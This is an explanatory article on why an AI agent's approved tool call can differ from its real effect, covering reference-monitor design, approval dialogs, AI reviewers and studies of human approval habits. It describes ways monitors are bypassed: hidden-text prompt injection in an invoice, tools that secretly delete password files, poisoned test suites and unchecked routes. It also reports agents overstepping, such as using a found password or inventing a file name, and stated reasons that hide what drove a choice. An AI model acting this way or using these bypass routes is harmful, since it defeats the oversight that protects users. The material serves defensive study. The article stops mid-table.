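# Closing the gap between an AI agent's declared action and what it actually does

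## How can an approved action differ from the one that is carried out?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, which other software then carries out. Agents already write code, run it, search the web and operate business software. Because some of their actions cost money or destroy data, many agent products add an approval step, in which the agent announces an action and a person or program must allow it before it happens. The approval applies to the announcement, but the user cares about the resulting change in the bank account or on the disk. Separate software makes that change a little later, by its own rules, so a person can approve one action and get another even if nobody lied.

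### One step of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text, so developers wrap it in a program called a harness to let it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, one long text that it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is `shell`, which runs commands on the user's machine, and the arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single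 user request.

Suppose a user asks a bookkeeping agent to "pay the Acme invoice that came this morning", a €1,840 invoice from a supplier. The model reads the invoice and outputs a call to a tool such as `pay_supplier`, with the payee "Acme", the amount "1,840" and the currency "EUR". That call is the *declared action*. The harness holds it and passes it to the *monitor*, the human or software that allows or refuses actions. If the monitor allows the call, the harness hands it to the *executor*, here the company's payment software, which looks up Acme among its payees, finds an account number and instructs the bank. The *effect* is that €1,840 moves from one account to another. A line such as "payment sent" then goes back into the prompt, and the model continues.

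A coding agent that has just fixed a bug might run the project's test suite, the small programs that check whether the code still works. Its declared action can be just `pytest`, the name of a common testing program. The executor is the command shell, and the effect is whatever the tests do when they run.

In both cases the model does not receive the code that carries out the action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that, for tools a developer supplies, the model receives the tool's description and argument format, and later the result, but never the implementation. It picks `pay_supplier` based on a description somebody wrote, then sends the monitor a further description.

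Software monitors work from much the same material. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model stands in for the human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's own prose and the outputs of earlier tools, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. The stated aim is to judge what the agent did rather than what it said, but the tool call under review has not yet run. Although it is more exact than a sentence of prose, it is still a statement about a future action. The corresponding reviewer in Codex gets more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the exact request and a compact transcript that includes tool outputs. It can also look things up with read-only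 access, but rarely does.

### The condition an approval has to meet

Write *d* for the declaration and *s* for the state of the world at the moment of the check: the account balances, the list of payees, the files on the disk. The monitor's decision is M(d, s), and its value is either "allow" or "refuse". Time passes. The executor takes the same *d* and acts on it in a later state *s′*, which produces the effect E(d, s′). Let A(d, s) stand for the set of effects that the monitor meant to allow when it approved *d* in *s*. The approval covers the effect if

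E(d, s′) belongs to A(d, s), for every state s′ in which the executor might act.

The condition must cover every possible *s′* because nobody knows at the time of the check which one will occur. For the Acme payment, the set A is small: €1,840 moves once, from the company to the firm that sent this invoice. For the test suite, A is much vaguer. Someone who approves `pytest` means roughly "let the tests run, write their temporary files and report the outcome", but would struggle to say exactly what that approval covers.

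M depends on *s* as well as *d* because the same declaration can be harmless in one state and destructive in another. The command `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes to a project, which does no harm if there are none. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two additions that give the monitor more information about *s*. The monitor now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard work, and it checks whether the destination for a code upload is public or private. Any real monitor still has access to only a small part of *s*.

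A monitor can also judge badly, which is a separate problem. In an experiment that Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the approval prompts of a coding session. Only 143 refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The danger was visible in the text, so a more careful approver would have done better. More care doesn't help when *d* deserves approval as written but leads to an effect outside A. Habitual approval connects the two problems. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a person who clicks by habit probably hasn't meant to allow anything very definite, so the limits of A are unclear.

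Shipped products fail the condition too. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five security advisories for coding agents and agent-building software, published between 13 and 16 October 2026. In all five cases, the software could run something that no approval covered, either because it checked something other than what it ran or because it had no check.

### Five sources of difference

An approved action can have a different effect if the *state changed* between the check and the execution. Security engineers call this flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Suppose the monitor approves the Acme payment at 10:00 and the payment software processes it at 10:20. If a colleague pays the same invoice by hand in between, Acme receives €1,840 twice, even though the payee and amount are correct. Similarly, if a teammate merges new code into the project after the approval, `pytest`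 runs tests that were not there when the monitor approved the command.

A *name can resolve to another object* even when no time passes. If a payee list contains an Acme Ltd and an Acme GmbH, someone who approves a payment to "Acme" may have one firm in mind while the software picks the other. Putting the account number in the declaration would settle which firm gets the money, but it would not help if a colleague had already paid the invoice, so the two problems need separate treatment. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode's monitor blocks such a deletion, but it is poorly placed to work out which job is the right one. It does not see tool outputs, so it cannot tell whether the model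 got a job number from a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hostile text can also enter through tool outputs.

The same command name can also refer to different programs. When the shell receives `pytest`, it runs the first program with that name that it finds in a list of folders, and that list can differ between machines. Tool names can also change meaning. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them, and Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools during a session. A tool name that a user approved earlier may therefore refer to something different later.

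The monitor and executor may also *read the text of the declaration differently*. An English reader takes the amount "1,840" to mean one thousand eight hundred and forty, but payment software set to German conventions reads the comma as a decimal point and sends €1.84. Nothing has changed in the world and there is only one Acme, yet *d* has two meanings. Shell commands leave far more room for this problem than numbers do, because a shell is a programming language with its own rules for quoting, joining and substituting text. If a monitor parses a command by simpler rules than the shell's, it can approve one command while the shell runs another. In effect, the monitor has to predict from the text alone what the executor will do. Auto mode's written instructions try to narrow the difference by telling the monitor to treat a chain of commands as a single action and, where a script would assemble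 a command, to judge the assembled command.

Sometimes the declaration is accurate but *omits effects*. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) built a tool called `validate_patch`, which is described as checking that a proposed code change is well formed. It does so, but it also deletes a system file that holds group passwords, and neither the call nor the output shows the deletion. In another set of attacks, they planted harmful code in a project so that it ran whenever the agent ran the tests or loaded the project's code. They tried both kinds of attack on Drift, a defence that draws up a plan from the user's task and compares every tool call with it. All 85 attacks through a malicious tool succeeded, as did all 85 through a poisoned project. The second result is unsurprising, since any sensible plan for fixing a bug includes running the tests.

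A declaration can omit effects without any hostile intent, and some omissions are unavoidable. Joos and Pradel also measured ordinary coding tasks with no attack. Each task ran for at most 40 rounds of the agent loop and led, on average, to 28,167 requests to open files, start programs, use the network or manage processes, each of which their system had to allow or deny. That is about 700 requests per round even if every task used all 40 rounds. No declaration could list them all, and nearly all of them are unimportant. But a declaration leaves out the important effects along with the unimportant ones. For example, if `pay_supplier` also put Acme's account on a list of trusted payees, so that the next payment needed no approval, the approver would want to know.

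An agent can also cause an effect through *a route that nobody checks*. A company may put a monitor on `pay_supplier` but forget that the same agent can pay through the bank's site, which is open in a web browser the agent can operate. The monitor does not check payments made there. Similarly, according to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A call may also reach a monitor too late to be blocked. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the developer's application, including any monitor inside it, receives the call.

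Designers leave some routes unchecked on purpose. OpenAI's Auto-review examines only actions that ask to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside the company, in which 720 out of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer and 713 of those were approved. The other 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. This is reasonable as long as the sandbox blocks everything the reviewer would have refused. For example, a test suite that stays within the sandbox's limits runs unreviewed, so those limits are the only protection against any harm it could do. A reference monitor, the textbook ideal of a checking mechanism, is always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify, so it would leave no route unchecked by accident.

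### Mistakes, attacks and faulty tools

Knowing where the difference arose does not settle who or what caused it. If the money went to the wrong Acme, the model may have confused two similar names, or the company's payee lookup may have a bug. The invoice may also have contained a notice, perhaps in white type on a white page, that the supplier had moved to a new bank, with different account details. This would be a *prompt injection*, which is text in material the agent reads that the model mistakes for instructions. It is at least possible that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own, and picked the account for that reason.

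Anthropic lists prompt injection, misalignment and two kinds of mistake as reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. In the first kind of mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is private. In the second, the agent understands the goal but is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic built its monitor mainly around these two kinds of mistake, for which it had specific examples, and wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites rates of up to 17.1% for actions that were benign but outside the scope of the task.

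Rashidi also separates what a model is persuaded to decide from what the operating system then does with that decision. Even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if nothing limits its actions, while an attacker who controls a model gains nothing if the software that would execute its requests refuses them. On this view, one can check only whether the effect stays inside A and leave open why the model chose the action.

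The cause still matters in one respect, because it determines which states *s′* can occur. If mistakes are the only worry, a company might reasonably decide that two people paying the same invoice within twenty minutes is rare enough to accept. But Joos and Pradel assume an attacker who can add text to what the model reads, supply tools, leave scripts on the machine and alter the project's code, while the user, the agent's harness and the core of the operating system remain trustworthy. Such an attacker can deliberately create a state that would almost never arise by accident, so the condition has to hold in that state too. A percentage measured on a fixed set of test cases cannot establish that. Auto-review refused 99.3% of the synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this class to provide deterministic guarantees.

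## What must a checking mechanism guarantee?

Security engineers learned long before language models that testing alone cannot show that a check works. By the early 1970s, "tiger teams" were testing computers by trying to break into them, and no known team had failed. Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that even a failed attempt would not have shown that the machine was secure. Fixing the flaws a team found did not show this either, because nobody could tell how many remained. The study, which a panel of experts prepared for the US Air Force, therefore set out the properties a checking mechanism must have for analysis to establish that it works. Designers of agent systems still cite the resulting concept, the reference monitor.

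### The malicious user

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Otherwise it had to run separate machines or clear every user for the most secret data on the system, and the panel thought ending these practices might cut operating costs by 20 to 40%. But sharing exposed the system to the *malicious user*, who has legitimate access to the machine and can write and run programs to subvert the operating system that keeps users apart. Locks and guards could not stop this threat. Commercial operating systems had controls only against accidents, because their designers had not expected anyone to attack from inside.

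A coding agent is in much the same position. It has legitimate access, it routinely writes and runs programs, and a prompt injection can make it follow an attacker's instructions.

The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), explains why the attacks succeeded. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the operating system usually ran with this protection off because it needed to reach everything. In most systems, its service functions could not determine which program had called them, so they could not judge whether a request was valid. Every successful attack that the panel analysed depended on the attacker's program, or the operating system acting on its behalf, making a reference to data or a program that the user had no right to use. The panel proposed checking every reference, including those the operating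 system makes for a user.

### The concept and the mechanism

The reference monitor is the idea that a system checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table. Each row is a *subject*, such as a user or program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file or device. If P[u, o] is the set of operations in the cell for subject u and object o, then a request by u to perform operation r on o goes ahead only if

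r belongs to P[u, o].

In the row for the bookkeeping agent, for example, the cell for the payee list might contain only "read".

Anderson kept this concept apart from the *reference validation mechanism*, the combination of hardware and software that implements it. The rule above is simple enough to be obviously correct. A program that applies the rule can have bugs, and other programs may be able to alter it or go around it. Anderson therefore placed three requirements on the mechanism:

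- It "must be tamper proof", because anyone who can alter it can make it allow anything.
- It "must always be invoked". If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to test.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and someone must be able to assure that these are complete. Otherwise there is no basis for certifying that it works in all cases.

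Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware limited each user program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, even when the operating system was acting for a user. The check was therefore not always invoked. Even if all of GCOS III counted as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Nor was it tamperproof, since several teams had already broken into it.

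Each of these properties is of little use without the other two. If the company with the Acme invoice puts a small payment monitor on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach, the monitor still misses any payment the agent makes through the bank's website. If every payment passes the monitor but the list of approved account numbers is in a folder where the agent saves files, one mistaken edit could make the monitor check every payment against a wrong list. The company could close both gaps with a large program that interprets several number formats and makes exceptions for dozens of suppliers. But then nobody could establish that the program never reads "1,840" as €1.84, or that none of the exceptions lets a payment skip the check, so the company would be relying on the other two properties without knowing whether it had them.

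### Every access, every time

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection. One of them, *complete mediation*, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. This is close to Anderson's (1972) "always invoked" requirement, but it explicitly covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. For an agent, the checks would also need to apply when the harness starts its tool servers or resumes an interrupted session.

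They also advised scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of a check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result, or it will keep granting access that is no longer allowed. A user who clicks "don't ask again" creates such a result, and an agent that acts on an hour-old approval relies on one.

Reusing earlier decisions is attractive because checking every request anew takes time and money. AgentBouncer, the defence that Joos and Pradel built, intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system and can refer them to a language model for a decision. Referring all of the roughly 28,000 requests in an average coding task would cost about $13 and take 25.5 hours. Fixed rules settle 96.69% of the requests and remembered decisions settle another 3.28%, so the model decides only about eight, which takes 25 seconds.

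The remembered decisions behind those savings also made the system slightly less secure. Of the 340 attacks in the evaluation, 36 succeeded, two of them because of a remembered decision. In one case, the model had let a harmless command read a file about the processor and had extended the permission to all of `/sys`, a folder of information about the machine. When a malicious tool later read another setting there, the system allowed it without consulting the model. The setting was not very sensitive, and the model allowed the same read in other runs.

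A remembered decision can also become outdated. If an attacker rewrites a script after the model has allowed it to run, the old permission still covers the new version. AgentBouncer limits the damage by separately checking the rewritten script's requests to open files or contact servers. A system that checked only the command to run the script would have no later opportunity to stop it.

### Small designs and safe defaults

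*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that normal use doesn't reveal flaws that open unwanted paths, because ordinary users don't try forbidden things. Finding these flaws takes techniques such as line-by-line inspection, which are practical only for a small design. Monitors that use a language model have trouble meeting this standard. Joos and Pradel present AgentBouncer as following the reference monitor concept, and the part that intercepts requests could be small enough to inspect. But AgentBouncer relies on a language model for the difficult decisions, and nobody can verify that model line by line.

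*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) lists simplicity and complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive". By then, least privilege, which gives each program only the rights it needs, had become a staple of security practice.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to E. Glaser. It makes a designer's omissions easier to notice. If the designer forgets to list a permission, legitimate work stops and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets a harmful action through, and perhaps nobody finds out.

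Refusing by default can also make an agent nearly useless. Joos and Pradel ran AgentBouncer without its language model, so it denied everything outside a fixed list of 60 permission rules. No attack succeeded, but on tasks without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 72.94% to 8.24%, mainly because it could no longer write to the project it was supposed to repair. A strict default needs a permission list that fits the task, and for open-ended work that list is hard to write in advance.

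### A dialog before each tool call

We can turn these properties into questions about any agent deployment. For example, a harness might show a person a dialog before each tool call, roughly as Claude Code does in its Manual mode. (According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode instead.) In an example from Anthropic, the dialog shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and not be asked about it again, switch to auto mode, or refuse.

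The dialog does not provide complete mediation, because it checks only some tool calls and leaves many effects unchecked. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking. Choosing "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves a rule for all later sessions in that project, and the rule still applies if the tests change. Even when the dialog appears, one click covers everything the tests do while they run. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule against reading or editing a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to file commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

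Many users also switch the dialog off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A monitor is tamperproof if neither the agent nor anything it starts can change it. Claude Code does fairly well here, because the harness enforces the rules and instructions in a prompt cannot change them. However, it normally stores saved rules in a file inside the project the agent is working on. The harness has special rules for writes to that folder, and it ignores any line in the project's own settings files that would start a session in auto mode or without prompts. To keep every process away from a file, Anthropic recommends a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

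It is more doubtful that anyone could verify the whole check. To match a command against its rules, Claude Code splits compound commands, looks past wrappers such as `timeout`, and recognises the read-only forms of other programs. Each step is sensible, but together they amount to a partial model of a programming language, and Anthropic says that a rule blocking a command is not a security boundary around the program. The person answering the dialog is also part of the mechanism, and people get worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

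Finally, a checking mechanism must handle cases where the check yields no clear answer. Claude Code follows Saltzer and Schroeder closely in these cases. In Manual mode, it asks the user about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. In auto mode, it denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict.

### The trusted computing base

Anderson's remark that exempted programs become part of the security apparatus leads to the more general idea of the *trusted computing base*, which consists of all the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy. Calling a part "trusted" means only that security depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust.

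For the dialog harness, the trusted computing base includes the harness, the file of saved rules, the terminal that displays the command, the shell, the operating system and the person who clicks. It also includes anything that runs without a check, so once a user has exempted `npm test`, the project's tests are part of the base, even those a stranger contributed recently. The language model that chooses the actions should be outside the base, because the monitor is meant to enforce the policy whatever the model chooses.

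*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is unusually explicit about what must still be trusted in a monitor whose core functions have mathematical proofs: the code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, the compiler, the programs that scan data, and the tools, which must have only the effects they declare. Something must also protect the monitor from modification, and the boundary the paper uses for this inside a Python process does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

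Other agent monitors rely on assumptions for some of the three properties. The design in *Kairos* (2026) ensures that the monitor is always invoked, but the paper assumes that the monitor is tamperproof and small. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for a program placed between the model and its tools, assuming there is no other path to the tools. Operators have to prove or measure whether a real deployment matches such assumptions.

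### Watching is not enforcing

A reference monitor makes an operation wait for its decision, so a refused operation never takes effect. A component that reacts only after an action has happened is not a reference monitor, even if it observes every action.

Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with an existing defence, AgentSentinel, which observes events on the machine, asks a language model to judge them and kills the process responsible if the verdict is bad. One test used `validate_patch`, the tool that secretly deletes a file of group passwords. AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task. Across all 340 attacks, 33.82% succeeded against AgentSentinel and 10.59% against AgentBouncer. In 24 cases the attack took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process,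 and in 37 more it took partial effect before then, for example by sending a truncated message to the attacker's server.

Late reaction accounts for less than half of the difference between the two systems. A success rate of 33.82% means 115 attacks succeeded, so if AgentSentinel had stopped those 24 in time, about 27% would still have succeeded. Some of the rest got through because AgentSentinel could not inspect the web address or content of a network request. Others involved actions it did not monitor at all. For example, killing an unrelated background process raised no event to check, so blocking in advance would not have helped, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

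Saltzer and Schroeder discussed *compromise recording*, in which a system reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. This can be enough if the owner can repair the loss once it is known, as when an army replaces a leaked battle plan. Likewise, a log of an agent's edits may be enough if the developer can restore the old files, but it does not bring back €1,840 or make a leaked password secret again. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that designers rarely used the approach, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes tamper-evident records a central component, but uses them alongside checks before an action.

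### A sound monitor can enforce a bad policy

A mechanism with all of these properties ensures that a system follows its policy, even if the policy is bad. Anderson wrote that the reference validation mechanism "is not a model of secure computing". It confines running programs, and a separate model has to define what counts as secure. The concept also assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, the hardware works and nobody has broken into the building.

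Even when a monitor enforces a policy exactly as written, a small change to the policy can block a legitimate task and permit an unwanted action. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy has two permissions, which the monitor searches in order: one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. Suppose an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission does not cover B, so the legitimate task fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the task does not allow.

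A policy can also lack a rule it needs. In another of their examples, an agent should send the public part of a private report to Alice, whose address it looks up in a directory. If the policy requires only that the text be public, the agent can send Alice unrelated public text instead. If an attacker has compromised the directory, the message goes to the wrong address even though the monitor followed its lookup rule.

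Human approval has the same limitation. The monitor can require approval for one exact call and ensure the agent uses it only once, but it does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly. A reference monitor can at best keep the effect within the set the approver meant to allow. The approver has to know what the action will do to choose that set well.

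## What should an agent declare so that an approver can judge it?

Many agents attach a short reason to a tool call, such as "paying the invoice the user asked about", and a busy approver may read little else. But a reason doesn't authorize the action, and it is poor evidence of why the agent chose it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that the agent instead make a set of precise claims, which a server compares with facts it holds itself.

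### Why a stated reason is not enough

Even a true reason may not justify an action. The bookkeeping agent may accurately explain that it is using a new account number because the number was on Acme's invoice, but an invoice is not authorization to change where the company sends its money.

An agent's stated reason can also leave out what drove its choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question was asked with and without a hint, such as a sign that the user favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the models acknowledged its influence in their written thinking 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. The reason in an approval dialog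 is probably more like the answer than the thinking, because the model writes it for someone else to read.

Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from agent work, and the rates depend on the method used to classify the texts. In earlier work, Young found that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Still, even the best model left out the hint in about one case in ten.

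In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of odd model behaviour by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An approver who saw only the tool call would have had no sign that the name was made up. They also found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible thinking.

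### Claims that a server can check

In Zhu and Wang's design, approval depends on *typed claims*, which are entries with a fixed format and meaning, such as a number or the name of a tool. The agent can still write a summary for human readers, but it does not affect the decision. The agent declares the kind of task the user requested, the tool, the policy rules that apply, the level of risk, its own uncertainty and any untrusted material it has read. It also declares the expected effect: the operation, the objects it touches, upper limits on amounts or numbers of records, the data fields involved and the destination.

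The server checks these claims against the *payload* (the actual arguments of the tool call) and against its own records of what the user asked for, which tools exist and which of them suit the request, the current policy, and what untrusted material has reached the agent. The agent must also supply *digests* of the user's intent, the policy and the payload. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying record changes. If any digest differs from the server's current version, the claims are out of date and the server denies the call.

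For each numeric limit, the server requires that

payload ≤ claim ≤ limit set by the user's intent.

For data fields, it requires that

fields in the payload ⊆ fields in the claim ⊆ fields that the user's intent covers,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

Suppose the limit for the Acme payment is €1,840. A call that claims and sends €1,840 satisfies the rule. The server denies a call that claims €1,840 but sends €18,400, because the payload exceeds the claim. It also denies a call that claims and sends €18,400, because the claim exceeds the limit.

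Without any claim, the server could catch both errors by comparing the payload with the limit. The claim helps when the limit is loose. If the company lets the agent pay suppliers up to €20,000, a payment of €18,400 passes that comparison, but a claim of €1,840 would reveal an error, perhaps a misplaced decimal point. The claim would not help if the agent made the same mistake in the payload and the claim, which is quite likely when one model writes both. For this reason, Zhu and Wang treat the two as equally untrustworthy.

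The rule for fields works the same way. Suppose the payment tool accepts an optional field that adds the payee to the list of trusted accounts. The user's request covers only a payee, an amount and a currency, so the server denies any call that includes the extra field, whether or not the agent declares it. But if the tool's own code adds Acme to the list without such a field, the payload contains nothing about the change to compare with the request. Zhu and Wang say their design can't guarantee protection against malicious code inside an authorized tool.

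Typed claims also reduce the risk of misreading the comma in "1,840", because they store the amount as a number, without a comma. This works only if the payment software receives the same number.

The limit is harder to set correctly. The user said "pay the Acme invoice that came this morning" without giving an amount. If the server takes the limit from the invoice, anyone who forges an invoice can set the limit. The company would need an independent figure, perhaps from the purchase order. Zhu and Wang assume that the record of the user's intent is correct, but a real deployment would have to justify that assumption for every kind of task.

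### Allow, review or deny

If a comparison reveals a hard contradiction, such as a different tool or an amount above the limit, the server returns *deny*. It returns *review* for a softer problem, such as a missing policy rule or an understated risk, or for a fact it cannot look up. It returns *allow* only if everything matches and the tool is not high-risk.

The server then combines this result with the ordinary access rules and with any other controls on the effect. If allow < review < deny, the final decision is

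max(access rules, claim check, effect controls),

so the most restrictive result always wins. The agent's claims can therefore make a decision stricter but never more lenient. If the agent declares high uncertainty, the call goes to review, whereas a declaration of low uncertainty gains it nothing.

Payments are high-risk, so the correct Acme payment would go to review even with perfect claims. Review creates a draft and moves no money. If the agent doesn't declare that it relied on an invoice from outside the company, the server denies the call, even if the amount and account are right.

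When a reviewer approves the draft, the server must reload the current facts and repeat the whole decision before anything runs. But the formula has no term for the reviewer's approval, so a high-risk tool still gets "review" no matter how well the claims match. A deployment would need another rule to change "review" to "allow" once a person approves.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios from eight kinds of task, most of them with a deliberate fault. The server denied all 96 scenarios with a hard contradiction and sent all 32 with a softer problem to review. In weaker versions, it let 60 of the 96 hard contradictions straight through when any non-empty reason was enough, and 35 when it compared the main claims only with the payload and not with independent records. The independent records therefore account for much of the protection. But Zhu and Wang derived the expected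 answers from the same rules that the program implements. The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules, and is little evidence of how the rules would fare against an attacker who adapts to them.

Another experiment tested whether language models can write usable claims. Four models each attempted 12 invented tasks twice, with the required format and the relevant facts in the prompt. The checker's decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 attempts before feedback and 66 after it, because eight attempts got worse and three improved. When the models had to repair a deliberately faulty claim, 19 of 32 attempts succeeded. A later version of the checker, applied to the saved claims, lowered these counts to 70, 65 and 17.

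The totals combine models that performed very differently. Two models matched on all 24 of their first attempts, while another matched on only seven, mostly because it failed to produce the required format. The fourth matched whenever its provider returned a response. None of the 64 first or second attempts that should have ended in a denial led to "allow", so a company that used a weak model would mainly face delays and a long review queue.

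The step from review to execution remains untested. Zhu and Wang connected their checker to a working agent gateway, but every request that got through ended as a draft. Nobody has measured whether the second check catches changes that occur during review, and the experiments included no human reviewers.

Zhu and Wang adapted 12 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The existing controls already sent every harmful banking action in these attacks to review. The claim check denied all 12 instead, which is an improvement only if a reviewer would have approved some of them.

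### How closely people look

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

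Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). People who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to do so than those who knew of neither (70% against 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

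Respondents who inspected diffs, which show the lines changed in a file, were less likely to wave through destructive commands, changes to production systems, or access to secrets and personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The survey measured self-reported habits in an unrepresentative sample, and it did not cover lists of actions that users had approved in advance. The 64% figure is not an error rate, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

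*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or blocked an agent's commands against the clock. Mean accuracy was 66.3%. Wauters equates this with missing one threat in three, although blocking safe commands would normally lower accuracy too. Players missed only 11.7% of the plainly destructive commands but 64.7% of the threats that used `npm run analyze`, a familiar-looking command that runs whatever script the project defines under that name. The game displayed the harmful script in the history just above the prompt.

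Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine step before a new build. So more suspicion alone would not solve the problem, because it would also block legitimate work.

The game probably overstates how alert people are at work. About 34% of its commands were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. The testers in Anthropic's experiment each saw only one dangerous command and were far less likely to catch it. But the game's time limit may have caused mistakes that an unhurried developer would avoid.

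In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues also summarise *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

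Commercial products offer few alternatives to constant permission requests. The main one, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), is to let another AI model decide. The survey covers 21 research papers and open-source systems and also looks at commercial agents.

### What the approver should see

Better information in the dialog does help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The approver can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the user's instruction and with the earlier step that copied the raw rows into the file.

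In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests of this kind, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with these results from Hossain and colleagues:

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
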